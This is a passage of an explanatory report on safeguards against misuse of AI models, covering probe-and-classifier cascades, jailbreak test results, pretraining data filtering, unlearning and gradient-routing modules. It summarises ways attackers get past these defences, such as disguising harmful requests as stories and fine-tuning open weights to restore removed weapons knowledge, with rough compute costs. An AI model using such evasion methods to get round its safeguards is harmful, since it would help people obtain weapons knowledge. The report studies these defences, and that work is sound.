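In Anthropic's cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and f was about 10%. The average computing used was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of what running the better classifier on everything would use. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier, because each one only uses some extra computing and doesn't block the user. With newer models and better engineering, the whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier.

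### Probes and the 2026 system

Most of what remained was the cost of the first stage, which a probe can almost eliminate. To answer a prompt, the main model has to compute its activations anyway. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Unlike activation steering, a probe doesn't change the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the computation required for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-weight version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-weight version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

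Training a probe to watch an answer as it unfolds takes some care. An answer that turns harmful at the end still begins harmlessly, but its label covers the whole of it, so ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores z over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's share of the penalty by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

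Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. The positions that the probe scores as most harmful count most, and a harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Probes trained without the averaging and the weighting miss more attacks.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more. This helps because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

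| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. If that generation added something like the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the main model. Part of the saving comes from the updated second-stage classifier, which used a third of the computing its predecessor did, rather than from the design.

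The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the new system scored live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure was an increase over an unguarded model, measured on only 5,000 conversations with a different set of rules. The large improvement was in the computing required. They measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused slightly less than the final system.

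The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two tests also differed in the model being guarded, the prizes and some of the questions.

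### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to filter because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

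Early probes failed on long prompts because they averaged their scores over all the tokens. Suppose a probe gives each token of a 100-token harmful request a score of +8 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt whose average is above zero. The probe flags the request when it appears among 200 harmless tokens, because the average is +2, but misses it among 900,000 tokens of program code, where the average is almost −1. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

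To fix this, one version of the probe used the highest score anywhere in the prompt. It missed under 2% of the long attacks but flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts, because a long prompt gives the probe many chances to be wrong. The team eventually chose a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

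Training a probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The cost of training therefore influenced the design of even an add-on.

The team also built a cascade in which the probe decides when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the cases in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. That saving is relative to prompting Flash to classify every prompt, whereas Anthropic's 40-fold saving is relative to a smaller model trained for the job. Error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The uncertainty ranges for most of the settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

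Kramár and colleagues, who worked with the deployment team, report that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This counts as documented adoption, but they don't say which versions have probes, how much traffic the probes flag, or what happens to a flagged prompt.

As with the Laplace approximation, avoiding retraining has not been enough to make probes widespread. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI name three obstacles. Probes tend to be less accurate than text classifiers, they have trouble telling a harmful request from a harmless reply to it, and they need support from the software that serves the model. The team's own probe addresses all three. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model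 reading the text, and slowed output by only 0.6% when it ran on its own chip. However, the team allowed it to flag up to 5% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many in ordinary traffic, even if the test conversations were deliberately difficult.

### Why developers could adopt filters

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic explain why they keep the filter separate from the model. They write that the most direct approach would be to train the main model to detect harmful content itself, or to be more robust, but that this could damage its performance elsewhere, would make later fixes harder, and would complicate an already complex training process. They do not list the computing power that retraining requires as a reason.

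The researchers also tested a compromise, in which they retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and left the original unchanged. This classifier slightly outperformed a separate one a quarter of the model's size. Although it shares almost all of the main model's computation, its retrained weights are not used to answer users.

Because a classifier is separate from the model it protects, a safety team can respond to a new attack without waiting for the next version of Claude. The team can add the attack to the written rules and train a new classifier. Developers can also reuse text classifiers across models. Anthropic tested Haiku-based classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Probes are harder to reuse because each one fits the activations of a particular model.

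Developers can also easily measure a filter's drawbacks before anyone depends on it. In a shadow deployment, they can count how many real users the filter would have blocked and measure how much computing it needs. Damage from a change to the main model is harder to measure because it could appear in any task, including tasks nobody thought to test.

If a filter works badly, the developer can raise its threshold or switch it off without changing the main model. Anthropic's prototype classifiers refused 44% of requests, and the company replaced them. If it had trained the same caution into Claude, it would have had to retrain the model.

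These advantages made filters easy to adopt, but Anthropic also had a strong reason to want one. Its safety policy allows it to release a model with dangerous knowledge of weapons only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Sharma and colleagues did their work as part of that commitment. Refusal training alone had stopped only 14% of automated jailbreak attempts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the refusal rates of the three earlier systems in the first week after deployment to production traffic, so Anthropic seems to have used those systems before it had one that needed less compute. Medical researchers, by contrast, mostly ignore a calibration method that requires almost no extra resources. Being required to solve the problem may therefore have mattered more for adoption than how few resources the solution needed.

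### What filters leave unsolved

A filter does not remove anything from the model, a point that Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) apply to copyright in *Position*. They argue that producing the same outputs does not make a model as good as one that never saw the disputed data. In their view, the infringement is complete when a developer copies a work without permission, and a later filter can't undo it. The weights may also count as a copy, since someone with the right tools could still extract the text.

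As a legal argument, this assumes that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which several of the scholars they cite dispute. It also applies only partly to safety. Copying can itself create copyright liability, whatever the model later produces, but knowledge of how to make a weapon does harm only when somebody extracts it from the model. A filter that reliably prevented this would solve most of the problem. The argument still applies to the extent that the knowledge remains recoverable, so safety depends on the filter working every time and on nobody getting around it.

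Determined attackers still get past these filters. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When they had another model disguise harmful requests as stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

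Defenders reply that a filter is useful if it makes attacks slow and unreliable. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step process. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This understates the attacker's chances, since a real attacker could retry, look elsewhere for a missing step or make do with a partial answer.

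Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two such attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score less. A developer can respond by watching for accounts that repeatedly set off the filter and by updating the classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately did not do during its public test.

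No comparable reply exists for open-weight models. A company that hosts one can run a filter beside it, and Alfano and colleagues built their probe into two widely used programs for serving models. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals the weights of a closed one, can run it without the filter.

### When safeguards delay a release

Safeguards can also delay the release of a finished model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making safety and security measures keep pace with development.

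The essay also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, for other reasons. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause in releases could set the company back just as much, and it comes after the company has already paid to train the model.

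In Leike's terms, this is a time-to-deployment tax. An add-on can incur this tax when the developer makes it a condition of release, although the tax seemed at first to fall mainly on training-time methods. Under a policy like Anthropic's, which allows the release of a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards, a finished model may have to wait for its prompt and answer filters. If a new way of filtering pretraining data isn't ready in time, however, a lab can start the run without it and try again with the next model.

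## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning how to make a nerve agent by removing texts on the subject before pretraining. If this works, a failure of the model's prompt and answer filters would matter much less, and so would the theft of its weights. But developers have to choose the texts in advance, and they can't remove more later without repeating the pretraining.

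Removing the knowledge from a finished model would be more convenient than filtering the pretraining data. Many "unlearning" methods attempt this by training a model a little further to suppress what it learned about a topic, but the knowledge tends to come back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites many studies in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such safeguards.

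### Scoring and removing documents

A classifier gives every document d in the collection D a score s(d) for how harmful it looks. The developer chooses a threshold τ, keeps the documents that score below it, and pretrains a model from scratch on what is left:

D_kept = {d in D : s(d) < τ}

A lower threshold removes more dangerous texts but also more harmless ones. Much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A paper on how a virus infects cells could help a vaccine designer or a terrorist, and no threshold can separate those uses.

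Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, so scoring each one has to take little compute. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford built a cascade much like the one Anthropic uses for prompts. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92%, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then read the other 8% and keep those that mention pathogens in a harmless context.

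They estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the computing operations needed to train one of their models. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost of a filter depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it. Olmo 3 32B trained on ten times as many tokens, so the same filter would have cost roughly $58,000, or 2% of the $2.75 million for the full training run.

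*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compared six ways of scoring documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules in its prompt, did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned by the same method as Anthropic's prompt and answer classifiers, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole collection would have taken too much computing, so the small model scored it instead.

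The team also tried adding Sonnet as a second step, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents they had used to test the classifiers were too unlike real web pages. A shadow deployment would reveal such a problem in a prompt filter, but the team had to pretrain a model to discover it.

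### How much knowledge a filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion tokens of selected documents. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document the list of terms had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the general documents and 9.4% of the selected ones. For a more lenient version, they used the classifier on the selected documents and removed only 5.0% of those. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text twice.

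The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon maker would need, such as which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into cells. The model trained on unfiltered data scored about 50%, while the models trained on filtered data scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

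To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on text about biological threats. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. They resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards the team tried. Those safeguards included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics.

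Anthropic's result was much weaker. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and everything else. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

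(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had learned so little about weapons that filtering could lower its score by at most 8.7 points, and it achieved only a third of that reduction. The choice of threshold probably explains part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues chose one that left every harmless skill intact, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much.

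Both experiments tested models that are weak by current standards, using multiple-choice questions that are much easier than laboratory work. Neither shows how filtering would affect a model that can plan an experiment.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Models can learn a surprising amount from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on English documents, yet it picked up some French from phrases that English writers had quoted. A filter that removes whole documents has to throw away a great deal of good text to catch such fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. (Radford was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper.)

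Their classifier labels every token in a document. In one version of the method, the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them:

loss = − Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 otherwise. Another version also replaces flagged tokens with a blank marker, which keeps them out of the model's input.

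Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents. When they replaced the filtered tokens with a blank marker, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, and it answered patients' questions correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model.

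Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, models trained with token filtering were better at refusing medical questions than an unfiltered model. This contradicts earlier research, which had suggested that a model needs to know something about a harmful topic to recognise and refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford also found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. That would be very good news if it continued, but some researchers expect larger models to infer the missing facts from the science left in their training data. A model with 1.8 billion weights can hardly reason well enough to test this. Medicine is also easier to filter in one respect, because Rathi and Radford wanted to remove the whole field, whereas a lab filtering out weapons knowledge wants to remove only a small part of biology and chemistry.

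### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post in early 2026 why the company had decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. His post is the best direct evidence of how a leading lab made this decision. He began with filtering's main advantage, that nobody can jailbreak or steal knowledge the model doesn't have.

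Wei first objected that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, which fits the 2.9 points that Chen and colleagues measured. Removing more had mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he was not sure the lower risk would be worth the loss to scientists.

He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with search tools, because they can look up what they never learned. Anthropic had also tried filtering with this in mind but did not get enough assurance. To him, Constitutional Classifiers seemed to give strong protection and to be easier to update.

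Kyle O'Brien, a joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Anthropic should publish its evidence before others drew conclusions from it. Wei had not said how much useful knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, how sophisticated the filter was, or whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the broad-filtering experiment or extrapolated from simpler ones.

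O'Brien particularly wanted to know what Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with. If a filter removes 8% of a collection, including a lot of ordinary biology, and the developer fills the gap with random web pages, the model will do worse at biology for reasons unrelated to weapons. He wrote that in his own project, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of this damage. If Anthropic didn't do the same, it may have overestimated the damage a broad filter causes.

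He also suggested making two models from one filtered pretraining run. Almost everyone would use a version not trained on the dual-use material. The developer would train a second version further on the deleted texts and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. The second version would also need its own post-training, but not another full pretraining run. Removable modules are an attempt to solve the same problem through the model's architecture, and they can also produce two versions from one training run.

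O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, which supports what Wei said about search tools. A developer therefore needs to monitor what the model reads and writes, and once that monitoring is good, filtering the training data adds less. Filtering may still limit the damage when the monitoring fails. How much depends on whether the attacker can get the missing documents, and a novice may not know which ones to look for.

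Wei's argument covers only chemical and biological weapons. He did not rule out filtering out subjects with little beneficial use, and gave the example of papers on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested that developers could leave out research describing how an AI system might deceive people or sabotage their work. Losing this knowledge would matter to far fewer users.

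### Models that anyone can download

Wei's comparison assumes that the developer can run a classifier beside the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. O'Brien argued that those people can also undo refusal training, which leaves developers of open-weight models few options besides preventing the model from learning dangerous things. The problem is becoming more urgent as open models catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated the best open models to be four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The institute called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

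Filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but it may not last long enough. The 300 million tokens in the fine-tuning attack are only about 0.05% of what the *Deep Ignorance* models read in training. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

operations in all, which a single H100 chip can probably do in less than a day. An attacker would have more trouble finding the text, which is equivalent to some 3,000 books on biological threats. That is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but much less of one for a government laboratory. Attackers can also combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both together.

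In late 2026, O'Brien wrote that his paper had probably been too optimistic. He had once thought that an attacker who already had the right documents would gain little from a model that could read them. He changed his mind because he knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that program for him. He now considers filtering the simplest protection for open models, but an insufficient one, and thinks their developers have barely begun to invest in it. He wants them to work on models that resist learning dangerous material even when someone tries to teach it to them.

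### Which released models had filtered data

Filtering is more common in deployed models than the low adoption of techniques that require retraining would suggest. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs use "basic data filtering" as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The term could include long-established practices such as removing toxic text, so this doesn't show that most labs remove knowledge about weapons.

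OpenAI stated in the model card for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in 2025, that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), it reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. So OpenAI has filtered the data for at least two models, including GPT-4o, a closed model with a very large number of users.

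If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, those models also inherited its pretraining data filter. Reusing a base model for a long time can therefore spread a pretraining method to later models, as well as delay the adoption of a new one. METR's comparison of safety policies contains no sign of OpenAI's filter.

Meta also filters the training data for Muse Spark, the model behind its assistant. However, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model as likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before other safeguards, and gives its score on WMDP-Bio as 88.4%, almost the same as the 88.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The filter's effect can't be determined without an unfiltered Muse Spark for comparison, but it clearly didn't keep out dangerous knowledge as well as filtering did in O'Brien and colleagues' small models.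 Meta relied on refusals and monitoring to reduce the risk.

Meta later released an open-weight version of Muse Spark. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions extra safety post-training that Meta added because the weights are open, but doesn't mention filtered data. The open-weight model may have inherited Muse Spark's filter, but Meta emphasised post-training, the type of protection that fine-tuning removes most easily.

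The evidence that Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data is too poor for the model to count as a documented case. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data, hoping to keep the model below its threshold for stricter safeguards, and that the model did not end up clearly below it. Anthropic's statements support only the second claim. When it released the model, the company said it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Chen and colleagues describe experimental models and don't name a product.

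The most detailed disclosure about filtering hacking knowledge comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the weights were available to download by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability."

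Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and tested both on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so the removal put K3.1 Pro behind a model it would otherwise have beaten, but the released model is still very good at hacking.

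Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this a rare comparison and suggests that other developers publish the same figures. Few developers have disclosed even their filtering methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiments described above, EleutherAI complained that none of the companies that reported filtering had described how they did it. A researcher interviewed by Fortune attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright claims over the training data.

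### Whether retraining was the obstacle

The cost of retraining can't explain why Anthropic preferred classifiers. The company could have filtered the data for its next planned model, and filtering would probably add at most a few per cent to the cost. It also had much of the technology, since Chen and colleagues scored documents with the same type of classifier that screens Claude's prompts and answers. Wei objects that a narrow filter does too little and a broad one does too much harm. He doesn't mention the cost of a training run, and neither objection depends on it.

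Similarly, once OpenAI had built the filter for GPT-4o, it could reuse it for gpt-oss with little extra work.

The need to retrain still matters because it makes mistakes harder to find and correct. If a lab removes too much biology from its pretraining data, it can try to teach the model the missing material later, but if it removes too little, it has to wait for the next base model. The lab also has to choose the filtering threshold using small models. A pair the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost tens of thousands of dollars to train, which a large company can easily afford. But Rathi and Radford found that a filter's effect changes with model size, so even careful experiments on small models may not predict the result of the final run.

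Moonshot's choice suggests that timing can matter too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier, the company removed the security data from midtraining and reinforcement learning. It left the original pretraining unchanged. Changing it would have required a new base model with nearly three trillion weights. Moonshot may also have had no reason to change the pretraining, because it had traced the growth in hacking ability to the two later stages. But the knowledge K3 acquired in pretraining remained in the new model and might account for some of the 81%.

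Moonshot also had reasons to act quickly. Baptista notes that a week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot was about to release a downloadable model, which it could not protect with a filter on prompts.

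## Changing the architecture: removable knowledge and readable networks

A developer who filters virology out of the pretraining data has to make a second version of the model for users who need the subject, such as vaccine researchers. Gradient routing is a training method meant to produce both versions in one run. It confines most of what the network learns about a subject to a small set of weights, which the developer can later delete.

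### How gradient routing works

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training software calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing adds a mask to this step:

w ← w − η · m · g

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient and η is the step size. The mask m is 1 or 0, depending on what the text is about and where the weight is in the network. If m is always 1, this is ordinary training.

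Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call their method for removing a subject "expand, route, ablate". The developer first adds extra neurons to the network. On text labelled as virology, the extra neurons learn while the mask limits learning in the original ones. The original neurons still help predict this text, so the extra ones don't have to relearn English grammar. On other text, the weights learn as usual. After training, the developer sets the extra weights to zero, which should remove the network's knowledge of virology.

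The method can also work when some labels are missing. If a filter misses a document about viruses, the model learns from it like any other. With gradient routing, the extra neurons already specialise in viruses, so they respond to the missed document too and learn much of its content. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed only 20 tokens, such as "COVID" and "RNA". They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on virology to check whether the knowledge would quickly return. The error on virology text was still 0.18 nats higher, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average, compared with about 3% less on other text. The model also got worse at predicting virology words that were not among the 20.

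Even so, the researchers had to tune the method carefully, and they worried that tuning might be too expensive for larger models. They thought that if the whole approach failed, the most likely reason would be that its alignment tax was too high.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved 64 of the network's 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology updated only these reserved weights. On a tenth of the other text, the team switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text, including any biology the labels had missed, trained the whole network normally.

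They tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% as biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the model with masking was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, so it had the better trade-off.

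It was also slightly worse at general text than a model trained on everything, and making up the difference would take about 5% more computing. If the same percentage held for Olmo 3 32B, whose main pretraining run cost about $1.95 million, the extra computing would cost nearly $100,000. That is more than the roughly $58,000 a filter would have cost, and the developer would also have to pay for something like the filter, because gradient routing needs a classifier to label the text.

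The method is more expensive, but it tolerates the classifier's mistakes. In a separate test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish while leaving 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million. The share that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest of these is tiny.

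### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an alternative that takes less compute. It tries to suppress knowledge of the subject in a finished model. Some methods lower the probability of the unwanted text, some scramble the activations it produces, and others push the model towards guessing. All of them change the weights, so they count as training-time methods here, but they don't require a new pretraining run or a change of architecture.

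Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each of their models needed to match the biology performance of the model trained on everything. The comparison included RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations.

| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
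| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

To restore the masked model's knowledge, an attacker would need two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained (about 137 million tokens), but reversing RMU would take less than a tenth as much. Some of the masked model's resistance may reflect its weaker general ability. When the team compared it with filtered models that were equally weak at general text, it relearned at about the same rate as the one trained without biology articles.

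Other experiments have had similar results. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) reversed one unlearning method within ten steps of fine-tuning. They also found that unlearning a single Wikipedia article damaged the model's knowledge of facts in related articles just as quickly. They cite a finding that storing the weights at lower precision, which developers often do to save memory, can bring back the forgotten material.

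Unlearning takes very little computing, but these experiments suggest that it is too unreliable, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's explanation. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that labs neglect training-time methods because they take too much computing.

### GRAM's removable modules

The most developed form of gradient routing is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. AE Studio, a software and research company, developed it in collaboration with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added several small modules to every layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

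h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the general-purpose part, which is always on, and every other E_i is a module. The switch m_i is 1 if the user may access that module's subject and 0 otherwise.

On virology text, the general part and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, while the general part learns from it only some of the time (about half in the main experiment) and is otherwise frozen. Freezing the general part more often isolates virology better but makes the model worse at it. On ordinary text, the software sometimes switches on a random module, so the general part learns to work with or without one.

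The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with models trained on filtered data, and found that GRAM retained and removed knowledge about as well as the filtered models did. Training the five filtered models took five times as much computing as training GRAM once.

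They measured this by finding how far into its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the text equally well. A model can score well above zero on this scale for a topic it has never seen, because much of what helps it predict a story about aliens, for example, comes from stories about other things. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM with one topic switched off did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training, compared with 65% for a model that had never seen stories on that topic.

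The team also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, but did much less to undo GRAM or filtering. However, the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the removed knowledge.

They repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. This is encouraging, but what matters to someone worried about bioweapons is absolute performance, and Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that larger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects.

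Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the GRAM results preliminary. It says that the method has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be."

### Cheaper ways to get removable knowledge

One comparison in the GRAM paper weakens the case for a new architecture. Roland and colleagues also pretrained a model on filtered data, froze it, and used LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, to train a small set of extra weights on each sensitive subject. The developer can attach or detach these weights much like a GRAM module. This method did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment and at every model size, with the same total computing, and it leaves pretraining unchanged apart from the filter.

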